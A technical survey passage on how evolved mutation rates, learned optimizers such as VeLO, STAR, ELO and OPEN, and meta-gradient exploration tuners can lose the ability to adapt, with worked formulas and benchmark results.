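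Some newer algorithms guard against vanishing mutation rates without making the rates hereditary. The algorithm in *A Flexible Evolutionary Algorithm With Dynamic Mutation Rate Archive* (Krejca, 2024) gives rates a minimum chance of selection and tries higher ones when the search stalls. *Anytime Analysis on BinVal* (2026) studies an algorithm that adjusts a single rate but never lets it fall below a set limit.

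### When a low rate becomes permanent

A mutation rate of exactly zero is permanent if the algorithm changes rates by multiplying them, because zero times any factor is still zero. It is also permanent if the rate also sets how often it mutates itself. Clune and colleagues tried a version of the second case in which programs with low rates rarely changed their rates.

In the main experiments of Clune and colleagues, and in those of Kumar and colleagues, a separate process changed the mutation rates. It continued even after the solutions had almost stopped mutating. Because it multiplied the rates, a positive rate could never become exactly zero, except through rounding. Some offspring therefore always had higher rates than their parents, but selection kept removing them. When Clune and colleagues varied the frequency of these changes over a 10,000-fold range, the rates fell to the same level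 at different speeds.

The rate can drift back up by chance, but only slowly. With the original Avida settings and no selection, a line of descent at a rate of 0.001 would typically need about 30,000 generations to drift as far as 4.6, which is twice the length of the experiment. An algorithm that accepts only strict improvements can block this drift. At a very low rate, nearly all offspring are identical to their parents apart from any change in the rate itself, so the algorithm rejects them and the change is lost.

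A search can also get stuck permanently while its mutation rate is still positive. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved this for algorithms that keep the current solution until they find a better one and shrink their mutations by a constant factor after each failure. Suppose a search is on a local peak, and its chance of jumping to a better region is 10% on the first attempt and halves with each further attempt. The chance that it never escapes is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. If the chance of escape fell more slowly, as 10% divided by the attempt number, the search would be certain to escape eventually.

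Rudolph suggests shrinking the mutations more slowly, which makes fine adjustments slow, or adding occasional mutations of a fixed size.

After the task changes, a search with a tiny mutation rate may recover if small mutations can still improve the solution. When a solution consists of continuous numbers and the change leaves it on a slope, about half of all tiny mutations are improvements, so a rule that enlarges mutations after each success can restart the search. In Avida, however, an instruction in a program either changes or stays the same, so a lower rate makes mutations rarer but no smaller. At a rate of 0.001, about 999 of every 1,000 offspring are exact copies, so selection has almost no improvements to act on.

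The wide-valley experiments by Clune and colleagues come closer to lock-in than any of the learning-rate tuners. The best fixed rate kept populations adapting, while the evolved rates stayed far too low through 50 changes of season. Selection within the system lowered these rates, whereas a fixed formula lowers AdaGrad's learning rate. But the evolved rates were not zero, so a rare mutation could still carry a population across the valley.

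## Learned optimizers run for longer than they were trained

Mutation rates in an evolving population keep changing throughout the search, but engineers usually freeze a learned optimizer before using it, so a bad run does not change its update rule. In a few experiments, researchers have instead let learned optimizers train themselves. Such an optimizer could in principle learn an update rule that prevents it from adapting further.

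### What the rule computes

A learned optimizer applies the same small network to every weight of the model it trains. The simple baseline used by Huang and colleagues has two hidden layers of 32 units. It receives 39 numbers per weight, including running averages of past gradients over three timescales and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed.

Many rules also have a hidden state, a set of stored numbers that carries information from one step to the next. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, describe the resulting loop:

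1. Calculate the loss and the gradient on a batch of examples.
2. Feed the gradient and the hidden state into the rule, which outputs a change for each weight and a new hidden state.
3. Add the changes to the weights and repeat.

Early designs used the hidden state of an LSTM, a type of network that learns what to store. The simple rule above stores only running averages, which follow a fixed formula and so cannot grow out of control by themselves.

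The outer loop trains a rule by applying it to a task for a number of steps, which is called unrolling, and scoring the run by the model's average or final loss.

### Why training on long runs is hard

The outer loop could calculate the meta-gradient by tracing the effect of the rule through every step of the run. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) shows why this fails. Suppose the rule has a single setting, a learning rate θ, and the loss has curvature *h* in some direction. A small change in θ at one step shifts the weight, and each later step multiplies that shift by 1 − θ*h*. If θ*h* is 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so the shift is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps and more than 10⁴¹ times larger after 1,000, and the meta-gradient explodes with it.

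A small change in an optimizer's settings can also abruptly change the result of a long run. On a loss curve with two valleys, slightly more momentum may carry a weight over the ridge into the other valley. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to very different final weights.

A common remedy is truncation, which divides the run into short windows and computes a gradient in each. This limits the explosion but brings back short-horizon bias. Metz and colleagues used truncation to tune Adam's learning rate for 10,000-step runs on handwritten digits, starting near the best value. The outer loop lowered the rate and made the results worse when the windows were short, but raised the rate and improved the results when they were 1,000 steps or longer. The summed gradients from the short windows tended to point in the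 opposite direction from the gradient for the whole run.

Evolution strategies avoid tracing the run altogether. The outer loop makes a random change ε to the rule, with standard deviation σ, and performs one run with the change added and one with it subtracted. From the two losses, *L*₊ and *L*₋, it estimates the gradient:

estimate = ε × (L₊ − L₋) ÷ (2σ²)

If ε and σ are both 0.1 and the losses are 2.0 and 2.4, the estimate is −2, so the outer loop raises the setting. The estimate involves no long chain of factors that could explode, and averaging over many random changes smooths out abrupt jumps. But each estimate is noisy, so the outer loop needs many runs.

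Metz and colleagues calculated both kinds of gradient and gave more weight to whichever varied less. The traced gradient had about 100,000 times less variance than the evolution-strategy estimate early in training, but about 10²⁰ times more by the end. They also lengthened the windows from 50 to 10,000 steps as training progressed. On image-classification tasks like those it was trained on, the resulting optimizer usually beat Adam, even after they tuned eight of Adam's settings.

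### From 100 steps to 200,000

The first modern learned optimizers worked only on short runs. Lv and colleagues retested an LSTM optimizer introduced by DeepMind researchers in 2016 and trained on 100-step runs. It still worked at 200 steps, but the loss rose sharply on much longer runs. Lv and colleagues also trained their own LSTM optimizer, RNNprop, on 100-step runs, and it worked for several thousand steps. On one small network it was still reducing the loss at 10,000 steps, though slightly less well than some hand-designed optimizers.

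Their design kept the rule's inputs and outputs within familiar limits. It divided each gradient by its recent typical size, as Adam does, and capped every weight change at 0.1. They also randomly rescaled the weights of the training tasks so that the rule could not rely on one good step size.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the problem with scale. In *VeLO*, they used about 4,000 processor-months to train one optimizer on a huge variety of small tasks. For each block of weights, an LSTM sets the weights of the tiny networks that calculate the updates. The LSTM's inputs include the model's current loss and the share of the planned run already completed. On all 83 tasks in the main benchmark, VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast.

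For most of VeLO's training, runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps. When Metz and colleagues tested it on runs of up to 100,000 steps, it worked well on some tasks, but on others the loss rose and fell erratically. Combining the gradients from ten steps into a single update fixed this, because a run of 100,000 steps then needed only 10,000 updates, well within the training range. Fine-tuning VeLO on runs of up to 200,000 steps also removed the instability, but took a lot of compute.

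Fine-tuning raised the limit but did not remove it. On a test model that predicted the energies of crystals, VeLO did much better than tuned Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than Adam and worse than in its own shorter runs. The released version therefore has an optional safeguard that combines gradients automatically in runs of more than 150,000 steps.

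Training was also unstable on large models. In language models with 100 million parameters, the weights grew until the internal signals became too large for the computer's number format, and many runs diverged. A very small penalty on large weights stabilized training. On a model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable even with this penalty and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

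### Continuing from a trained model

VeLO's training runs always started from random weights and ended at the planned step, so continuing to train an existing model was unfamiliar to it in two ways. Metz and colleagues split 20,000-step runs into two parts on 620 tasks and compared four ways of starting the second part:

- Letting the step count run past the planned total gave the worst final loss on 52% of tasks. In the examples they examined, the loss tended to drift slowly upward.
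- Clearing all of VeLO's stored values was the second-worst method. It often caused a large jump in the loss, followed by a partial recovery.
- Keeping the stored values but restarting the step count was the best of the four methods on 25% of tasks.
- Keeping everything and raising the planned total was the best on 49%.

VeLO learned during training to shrink its steps toward the end of a run, as engineers do with a decaying learning rate. A model at the end of such a run may hardly change any more, but a user can make VeLO take larger steps again by changing the planned run length, which is one of its inputs. The slowdown is therefore not permanent damage to VeLO, though it could look like lock-in.

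VeLO also had difficulty taking over from another optimizer. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for another 12,000. The loss jumped immediately but ended lower than it would have if Adam had continued. The network could evidently still learn, so the initial jump happened because VeLO had not been trained to start from weights that weren't random.

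### STAR's stability terms

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, looked for a design that would remain stable without training on long runs. They analyzed a rule made of two parts, ordinary gradient descent with rate α and a learned part that multiplies the gradient by *p*. On the noisy bowl used to study short-horizon bias, and leaving out the noise, one step in a direction with curvature *h* gives:

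new distance from the minimum = (1 − (α + p)h) × old distance

The distance does not grow as long as *p* is between −α and 2/*h* − α. Suppose *h* is 1 and the learned part is slightly wrong, with *p* = −0.001, so it moves the weight uphill. Without the ordinary part, the distance grows by 0.1% per step, which multiplies it by about 7 over a 2,000-step training run but by almost 500 million over 20,000 steps. With α set to 0.01, each step multiplies the distance by 0.991, so it shrinks.

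Their optimizer, STAR, has three safeguards:

- It adds the update of a hand-designed optimizer, based on Adam and momentum, to the learned update. The network controls the size of this extra term but cannot reverse its direction.
- Strong weight decay during the rule's training keeps the small network's weights low, and so limits the size of the learned updates.
- It divides the learned update by the typical size of recent gradients, which makes step sizes depend less on the task.

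These changes added only about six numbers to a rule with 197 weights. Harrison and colleagues trained both versions on 2,000-step runs. On longer runs, the original version diverged, while STAR remained stable for almost 100 times the training length. After training only on a small classifier of clothing images, STAR also worked on a Transformer with 175 times as many parameters, although the strength of the weight decay had to suit the task.

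A learned optimizer can be stable and still be slow. On the median task in the VeLO benchmark, tuned Adam matched STAR's loss in half as many steps. Adam needed more than three times as many steps as VeLO to match VeLO's loss. STAR was at a disadvantage because it had trained on a single task, but the comparison shows how much VeLO gained from its broad training.

### Restarts and expert guidance in 2026

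Huang and colleagues found a way to train learned optimizers on long runs with less compute. After each run, their method, ELO, saves the model from the point where its loss was lowest, which is usually just before progress stops or the loss begins to rise. With 80% probability, the next run starts from that model instead of from random weights. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a chain of runs can be much longer. At a restart probability of 90%, the longest chain reached 91,221 steps, compared with 5,153 at 10%.

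Frequent restarts alone made the outer loop unstable. An untrained rule makes many errors, and these add up late in a run. The resulting gradients were large and noisy, and in severe cases the rule's training collapsed. Huang and colleagues explain that a few such gradients can distort the running averages of the optimizer that trains the rule, so the damage continues even after the loss recovers. Adam's out-of-date averages cause a similar problem when an ordinary network's task changes.

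To prevent this, a hand-designed optimizer acts as an expert at first. Each update to the model is a mixture:

update = (1 − a) × expert's update + a × learned update

The share *a* rises from 0 to 1 during the rule's training. The weight in the outer loop's score shifts in the same proportion, from how closely the rule imitates the expert to how well it reduces the loss. Matching the direction of the expert's update counts for 70% of the imitation score, and matching its size counts for 30%. By the end of training, the expert has no influence, so the rule can learn to outperform it.

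Each rule was trained on four sets of tiny images, in less than seven hours on one graphics processor, and then used to train far larger models. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs after 50,000 steps. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple rule | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple rule, with gradually longer runs and some imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
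| Simple rule, with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO more than doubled the simple rule's accuracy on the Vision Transformer but added less than a point to Celo2's. Celo2 already has a stabilizing step that evens out the update to each weight matrix, so longer training probably had less to fix.

On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer that also evens out matrix updates. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it still beat AdamW but lost to Muon. By 2026, the best learned optimizers could compete with well-tuned hand-designed ones.

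These rules controlled only part of the training process. Huang and colleagues tuned an overall learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer, and lowered the learning rate on a preset schedule. VeLO, by contrast, needs only the planned number of steps. The falling rate may have made the later steps safer, so the results do not show that the rules would have stayed stable at a constant rate.

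### Optimizers that train optimizers

Training a learned optimizer is an optimization problem, so one learned optimizer can train another. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, tried this with an optimizer that they had trained on about 6,000 tasks and then frozen. It trained new optimizers from random weights about as well as Adam did for the first 10,000 steps, which was the length of the runs it had been trained on. Beyond that length, the new optimizers got worse. The same might happen when the frozen optimizer trains an image classifier for more than 10,000 steps.

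In the same role, VeLO matched or beat Adam at training several small optimizers but diverged on others. It kept improving an optimizer with the 2020 design, but when Metz and colleagues used it to train a new optimizer with VeLO's own design, the loss fell at first and then diverged after about 500 steps. They concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimizers were out of reach.

In these experiments, the optimizer doing the training stayed the same. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) instead started with ten random optimizers and used them to train one another, with no hand-designed optimizer at any stage. About every three hours, an outside procedure compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights and its trainer. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with another optimizer from the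 group.

At first, the optimizers diverged or learned slowly because every trainer was random. After several days, some matched Adam at a single fixed learning rate. Better optimizers were also better trainers, so progress sped up. By the end of the ten-day run, they outperformed Adam on the training tasks, even with Adam's learning rate tuned separately for each task.

### When a rule could lock itself in

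After a frozen rule has ruined a training run, an engineer can restore an earlier copy of the model, change the planned length of the run or switch to Adam. Researchers have automated this kind of switch with a learned optimizer that falls back on a hand-designed one when necessary. A frozen rule also no longer tunes itself, so its failure beyond the training horizon is a problem of generalization, not lock-in.

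A rule that updates itself has no such protection. Consider the simplest case, a learning rate θ that also sets the size of its own updates. If *G* is the meta-gradient, each update gives:

new θ = θ − θ × G = θ × (1 − G)

If *G* is 0.5 for ten steps, θ falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001. If the task then changes and *G* becomes −0.5, θ grows by 50% per step and takes about 17 steps to return to 0.1. But if θ reaches exactly zero, it stays there, like a mutation rate that changes only by multiplication. Hypergradient descent avoids this because a separate, fixed number sets the size of its changes to the learning rate.

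A self-training network has many more settings, but it faces the same danger if it reaches weights at which its update to itself is zero. It could also take a step so large that it destroys its ability to make useful updates. When the optimizer that became VeLO began to diverge on some test tasks during its training, the engineers went back to an earlier copy and doubled the batch size, which a system that relied only on its own updates could not do.

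In the 2021 experiment, selection provided a similar way to recover. If one optimizer stopped improving, the procedure could replace it with a copy of a better one or give it a new trainer. Selection copied existing optimizers and did not create new ones, so it would have failed only if all ten had stopped making useful updates. Instead, the group improved faster and faster.

Metz and colleagues report no run in which a single optimizer trained itself without selection, so their success does not rule out lock-in in such a system. The control test with Adam would also work here. If a stalled self-updating optimizer improved once Adam took over its training, its own update rule had been limiting its progress.

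## Meta-learners in environments that change

A meta-gradient tuner, unlike a frozen learned optimizer, keeps changing how its learner learns for as long as the learner runs. When the task changes, the tuner could restore exploration and speed up relearning, or it could already have reduced exploration so far that the learner can no longer adapt. Experiments in a small gridworld have produced both results, depending on what information the outer loop receives and what objective it is scored on.

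### The Two Colors gridworld

In *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021), Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a red square and a blue square. The agent gains a point for reaching one color, loses a point for reaching the other, and loses 0.04 points for every other move. After the agent reaches a square, that square reappears somewhere else. The two colors swap values every 100,000 steps.

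The agent observes only its own position and the positions of the squares, and it has no memory. Its behavior can therefore change only when its weights change, so it has to relearn the task after each swap.

The agent is an actor-critic, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts future reward. Both update every 16 steps. The actor also receives an exploration bonus equal to its policy entropy multiplied by an entropy coefficient. Ideally, this coefficient would rise after a swap and fall once the agent had found the right color. A small network sets the coefficient using the average reward in each of the last ten 16-step stretches, and the outer loop trains this network while the agent plays.

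### Standard and bootstrapped meta-gradients

Let *w* be the weights of the small network, *x* the agent's weights, *f* the agent's loss and β the outer loop's learning rate. The standard meta-gradient lets the agent make *K* updates, then adjusts *w* to reduce the loss at that point:

new w = w − β × gradient of f(x after K updates)

Its horizon is *K* updates. The bootstrapped version looks further ahead by using the agent's own later state as a target:

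1. The agent makes *K* updates.
2. It makes another *L* − 1 updates, with the small network still setting the coefficient.
3. The outer loop takes one more step from there, aimed at reward alone with no exploration bonus. The result is the target.
4. The outer loop adjusts *w* so that the first *K* updates would have brought the agent's policy closer to the target's:

new w = w − β × gradient of distance(target, x after K updates)

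The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The outer loop treats the target as fixed and does not trace the effect of *w* through the steps that produced the target. The agent would have made the extra updates anyway, so a larger *L* adds almost no computation.

The method also works on the harder problem of playing 57 Atari games, where an outer loop tuned many settings at once. Switching from standard to bootstrapped meta-gradients raised the median score from about 350% to about 610% of human performance. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the gain to the longer horizon.

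### How an outer loop can tune exploration away

The outer loops in the Two Colors experiments all received the same information about recent rewards but were scored differently. The results, from 50 runs of each version, varied widely.

| Outer loop | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, scored on reward alone | Exploration kept shrinking until the agent stopped adapting |
| Standard, with a fixed entropy bonus added to the score | Better than the best fixed coefficient |
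| Bootstrapped, *L* = 1 | The coefficient hardly varied within each 100,000-step phase |
| Bootstrapped, *L* = 7 | The coefficient varied widely, and the agent did better than with the best fixed coefficient |
| Bootstrapped, with the small network's coefficient used for every target step | The coefficient rose to its maximum and performance collapsed |

When the agent already knows which color is good, exploring less improves its next few updates. With *K* = 1 and *L* = 7, the outer loop covers the next seven updates, or 112 steps, so only about one window in 900 includes a swap. Almost all the evidence therefore favors less exploration. This is a form of short-horizon bias, but increasing *K* did not clearly help the standard version, so Flennerhag and colleagues attributed the problem to its objective.

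Seven updates are enough for the bootstrapped version because the outer loop only has to learn that more exploration helps when rewards have been low. It can learn this from the period after a swap, without predicting the swap itself. The small network can then explore more when rewards are low after the next swap.

Once a policy is almost certain, an exploration bonus has little effect on it. For a choice between two actions, let *p* be the probability of the favored one and *z* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) the difference in scores that produces it. The bonus pushes *z* back toward zero with a force proportional to:

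z × p × (1 − p)

This is 0.20 when *p* is 90%, 0.045 when it is 99% and 0.0009 when it is 99.99%. The small network cannot make up for this drop because its output cannot exceed 1. The meta-gradient shrinks too, since it depends on how much a change in the coefficient would move the agent's weights.

The standard outer loop, when scored on reward alone, comes closer to lock-in than any of the learning-rate tuners or evolving mutation rates. The system's own tuning removed the exploration, and later swaps did not bring it back. A fixed coefficient would have kept the agent learning. In a nearly identical setup, Luketina and colleagues measured a total reward of 1.24 for the best fixed coefficient. An agent that never changed its policy would finish near zero, because it would lose in one phase about what it gained in the previous one.

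It was also easy to prevent. Adding an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.1 to the outer loop's score was enough, because the outer loop could not lower that weight. Looking seven updates ahead also prevented it, without the bonus.

The last row of the table shows a failure in the opposite direction. If the target steps all include the exploration bonus, a high coefficient on the bonus produces a more random target, and matching that target requires an even higher coefficient. Basing the final step on reward alone breaks this loop. In the Atari experiments, leaving out that step could also make the tuning degenerate.

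### Information about recent rewards

Luketina and colleagues kept the Two Colors task but varied the information available to the outer loop. With no information, the outer loop tuned a single coefficient directly. With information about recent rewards, it trained a small network to set the coefficient, as Flennerhag and colleagues had done. In a richer version, the network also received the critic's predictions and their errors. The experiments also included a Q-learner, an agent that estimates the value of each action and picks the best one, except that with probability ε it picks at random. For this agent, the outer loop tuned ε.

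The table gives the average total reward over ten runs of 10 million steps. The standard deviations were 0.10 or less.

| How exploration was set | Actor-critic | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed setting | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Standard meta-gradient, no information | 1.29 | – |
| Standard, recent rewards | 1.58 | – |
| Standard, richer information | 1.62 | – |
| Bootstrapped, no information | 1.32 | 1.78 |
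| Bootstrapped, recent rewards | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| Bootstrapped, richer information | 1.79 | – |

For the actor-critic, giving the outer loop recent rewards mattered more than the choice of meta-gradient. The bootstrapped outer loop raised the entropy coefficient after swaps, which sped up recovery, only when it received those rewards. The coefficient stayed almost constant otherwise, and slow outer-loop learning does not explain this, because the outer learning rates that worked best were never the highest ones tried.

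To see what the small network had learned, Luketina and colleagues gave it five artificial reward histories. It set the coefficient highest when rewards were low or falling. It also responded differently to three histories that had the same average but different trends, so it was not reacting only to the average. In further tests, the most useful inputs were recent rewards and the critic's errors, both closely tied to the agent's performance. Adding data on which positions the agent had visited made results worse, probably because the network overfitted to that data.

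The Q-learner gained a great deal from tuning even without reward information, probably because its outer loop was scored in a way that already revealed changes. The target was the policy that would always choose the best action according to the agent's later estimates. Suppose there are four possible actions and the later estimates favor a different one in a share *s* of situations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from this target is then lowest when:

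ε = 4s ÷ 3

The outer loop targets 4% random actions when the later estimates disagree with the current ones in 3% of situations, and 40% when a swap raises the disagreement to 30%.

Under this formula, if a network stops learning because its units are dead, its estimates no longer change, so the disagreement is zero and the outer loop reduces exploration to zero as well. The tuning would then add to the damage, though freezing ε would not restore the network's ability to learn.

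### New gridworlds and faster changes

Two Colors keeps repeating the same two tasks, so the small network might only have learned to recognize them. Luketina and colleagues therefore also trained the Q-learner on randomly generated gridworlds with different walls and rewards, drawing one at random every 100,000 steps. One version drew from 4 gridworlds and the other from 1,000. Training for 20 million steps meant 200 draws, so with 1,000 gridworlds, about nine in ten draws would be new to the agent.

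| How exploration was set | 4 gridworlds | 1,000 gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed setting | 14.77 | 12.03 |
| Bootstrapped, no information | 14.79 | 11.71 |
| Bootstrapped, recent rewards | 15.00 | 13.36 |
| Bootstrapped, richer information | 16.03 | 13.63 |

With 4 gridworlds, even the largest gain over the fixed setting is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 gridworlds, the gain from richer information is more than four standard errors. The learned rule of exploring more when rewards fall evidently carried over to gridworlds the agent had never seen. Without information, the outer loop did slightly worse than the fixed setting, so the disagreement signal that worked well in Two Colors was not enough here.

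Luketina and colleagues expected tuning to help most when tasks changed quickly. Their results with the actor-critic agent in Two Colors only partly supported this. Richer information gave a clear advantage when the colors swapped every 50,000 to 500,000 steps, but when they swapped every 25,000 steps, no meta-gradient method beat the best fixed coefficient. At 10,000 steps, none of the agents learned at all.

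An agent that updates every 16 steps makes only about 1,560 updates in 25,000 steps, which leaves little time to explore, relearn and benefit. The experimenters also chose the fixed coefficient after seeing how several values performed over the whole run, which gave it an advantage. The tuners' failure at this speed is therefore not evidence of lock-in.

### OPEN, an optimizer for reinforcement learning

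Tuning a single exploration setting cannot repair a network whose units have died. Goldie, Lu and colleagues replaced the entire update rule with a learned optimizer called OPEN, which trains PPO agents, in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024). The games do not change, but the agents can still lose plasticity, as Dohare and colleagues' walking robot did.

OPEN is a small network with a memory of eight numbers for each of the agent's weights. It receives 19 inputs per weight, including the gradient, six running averages of past gradients and the weight's current value. Four of the inputs are more unusual:

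- how far the agent is through the whole training run;
- how far it is through its updates on the current batch of data;
- how deep in the network the weight is;
- how dormant the unit fed by that weight is.

Like the simple rule used by Huang and colleagues, OPEN outputs a direction *d* and a magnitude *m* for each weight, but it also outputs a noise level *s*. It calculates the update as follows, where *r* is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution:

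update = 0.001 × d × e^(0.001m) + 0.001 × s × r

OPEN then subtracts the average update from each update, which keeps the weights from growing out of control. It subtracts each result from the corresponding weight. Only the actor gets the noise term, since the critic does not need to explore.

The noise stays in the weights, so it accumulates. If *s* is 10, the noise typically moves a weight by 0.01 per update and by about 0.1 over 100 updates. This can change the agent's behavior and revive dead units. With dormancy as an input, OPEN could learn to add more noise where units have died.

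### Training on final return alone

Goldie and colleagues trained OPEN with evolution strategies, scoring each variant only on final return, the reward the agent earned per game at the end of its training. They gave no credit for exploration, for keeping units active or for doing well early. Each run on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, lasted 10 million steps, or about 39,000 updates, whereas the outer loop in Two Colors had a horizon of seven updates.

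The result was the reverse of short-horizon bias. OPEN's agents often earned lower rewards at first than agents trained with other optimizers, then overtook them. When Goldie and colleagues trained a separate version of OPEN for each of four MinAtar games, it clearly beat the other optimizers in three. A single version trained on all four games was the only learned optimizer with a higher average score than Adam, mainly because it scored about twice as much as Adam in *Asterix*. It did slightly worse than Adam in two of the other games.

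The share of dead units in OPEN's agents quickly fell to zero in three of the four games. It did not in *Freeway*, but OPEN performed well there too. Goldie and colleagues suggest that OPEN learned to revive units only when dead ones were limiting the agent's performance. A fixed penalty on dormancy might have hurt performance in *Freeway*.

Scoring an optimizer on final return does not reward it for keeping an agent adaptable after the run ends. OPEN's noise decreased during training. Its updates stayed about the same size while the weights grew, so they shrank relative to the weights, much as in the normalized networks studied by Lyle and colleagues. An engineer could signal to OPEN that a new run had begun, as VeLO's users can, but the updates would then act on larger weights. Goldie and colleagues report no test of whether an agent could learn a new game this way.

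A version of OPEN trained only on gridworld runs of 30 million steps usually beat Adam on shorter and longer runs as well. The exceptions were two types of gridworld at the shortest length tested.

### Removing OPEN's inputs and noise

To find out which parts of OPEN mattered, Goldie and colleagues removed them one at a time. For each version, they trained 17 optimizers on a shortened form of the game *Breakout* and tested each optimizer on 64 training runs. This comparison is much stronger than those in their main experiments, where they had the resources to train only one optimizer per setting.

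Removing the dormancy input sharply lowered final returns and greatly increased the share of dead units. Removing the noise or the information about a weight's depth also led to more dead units. Without either measure of training progress, returns fell too. The score did not count dead units, so the dormancy input must have helped by giving OPEN information it could use to reduce them.

These runs lasted only 200,000 steps, a fiftieth of the normal length, so they show that dormancy information helps early in training but not how well it protects an agent over many changes of task. Goldie and colleagues caution that dormancy alone is a poor measure of success, since a new network has almost no dormant units and performs badly.

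### Exploration in Deep Sea

Deep Sea is a task designed to test exploration. At each step, the agent goes left or right. Going right incurs a small penalty, but an agent that goes right every time receives a large reward at the end. An agent that chooses at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this over 10 steps and a 1 in 1 million chance over 20. Until the agent finds the reward, gradient updates make it more likely to go left.

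The original OPEN struggled with this task. Goldie and colleagues then trained separate update rules for the actor and the critic, reasoning that following the gradient is usually right for the critic but can move the actor in the wrong direction. They trained versions with and without noise on tasks of 4 to 26 steps, and also tested them on longer ones.

The version with noise earned more reward on long tasks and was the only one that worked across a wide range of lengths. Noise in the weights can change an agent's choices at many steps at once, which makes a long series of correct choices more likely than if each choice were randomized separately. OPEN also added more noise on longer tasks, although it received no information about their length.

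On short tasks, the noise slightly reduced returns, apparently because the agent sometimes kept exploring after finding the best policy. Continued exploration could be useful if the reward later moved, but the reward never moves in Deep Sea.

### Discovered reinforcement-learning rules

OPEN changes how an agent follows its gradients, but people still write the loss that produces those gradients. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) learns the loss too. A network shared by a large population of agents determines how each agent updates its policy and a set of extra predictions, whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. Meta-gradients train the shared network to improve the agents' performance. The resulting rules matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games not used in training.

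Some of the extra predictions anticipated the agent's future policy entropy. A discovered rule may therefore learn some useful warning signs by itself, whereas Goldie and colleagues had to choose OPEN's inputs by hand.

During discovery, DiscoRL replaced each agent after 20 million to 200 million steps, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a smaller scale. GREMLIN's own agents lasted between 100,000 and 1 million steps. GREMLIN's learned rule then trained new agents for 4 million steps, so by the end they were at least four times as old as any agent used in discovery. Like other learned optimizers, a rule discovered this way gets little training on very old agents.

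*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested DiscoRL's later rule, Disco103, in an environment that keeps changing because the agent's partner is also learning. The task was simulated flocking. When the partner learned from their shared experience, Disco103 performed about equally well however strongly the partners' movements physically affected each other. When the partner learned in a separate copy of the environment, Disco103 did much worse, and its score fell from −0.17 to −0.49 as this effect grew stronger. OPEN was less sensitive to how the partner learned, and MAPPO, a hand-designed method based on PPO, was hardly affected.

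Disco103 therefore did better with a partner that adapted to it than with one that changed independently. This did not hold in a navigation task, where training with an independently learning partner raised the success rate with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%.

Agents that learn together can also become too used to each other. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li attribute this drop to habits they call rigid conventions. The agents' weights were fixed during these tests, so the scores measure how well the agents generalize. The MAPPO agents might have learned to work with a new partner if they had kept training.

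Scoring an outer loop on an agent's whole lifetime can still leave the agent unprepared for changes that never occur during training. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) addresses this problem in games where the opponents also learn. Its method, DUOS, first trains an update rule to maximize lifetime reward. That rule may still do poorly against opponents trained specifically to beat it, so a further stage trains such opponents, adds them to the population and continues improving the rule against all of them.

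## Exploration that shrinks as a policy improves

Training can narrow a policy's exploration even without an outer loop, because it makes rewarded actions more likely and so the agent gathers less evidence about the others. If an action did badly in its first few trials, the agent may never try it enough again to judge it fairly.

A policy also becomes harder to reverse as it becomes more certain. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and picks the favored one with probability *p*. Policy-gradient training changes each action's score in proportion to its probability and its advantage, which is how much more reward it earns than the policy's average. If the two rewards differ by *D*, the gap between the scores changes, on average, at a rate proportional to:

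p × (1 − p) × D

This is 0.25*D* for an even split, about 0.01*D* at 99% and 0.0001*D* at 99.99%. If the rewards swap, an agent at 99.99% starts to correct itself 2,500 times more slowly than one at an even split. The time it needs to return to an even split is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), so recovery from 99.9% takes about ten times as long as recovery from 99%.

### A noise level that the robot learns

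In robot control, a single number, σ, can set how much an agent explores. PPO, the algorithm that trained Dohare and colleagues' walking robot, typically uses a network that outputs an average action μ, such as the force on each joint. The agent then adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Dividing σ by ten lowers the policy's entropy by 2.3 nats per action dimension.

PPO usually learns σ along with the network's weights. Let ξ be the noise in an action measured in units of σ, so that ξ = (action − μ) ÷ σ. In one dimension, each action pushes the logarithm of σ up or down in proportion to:

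advantage × (ξ² − 1)

A good action within one standard deviation (σ) of the average lowers σ, and so does a bad action further out. Once the average action is good, small deviations tend to do better than large ones, so σ falls.

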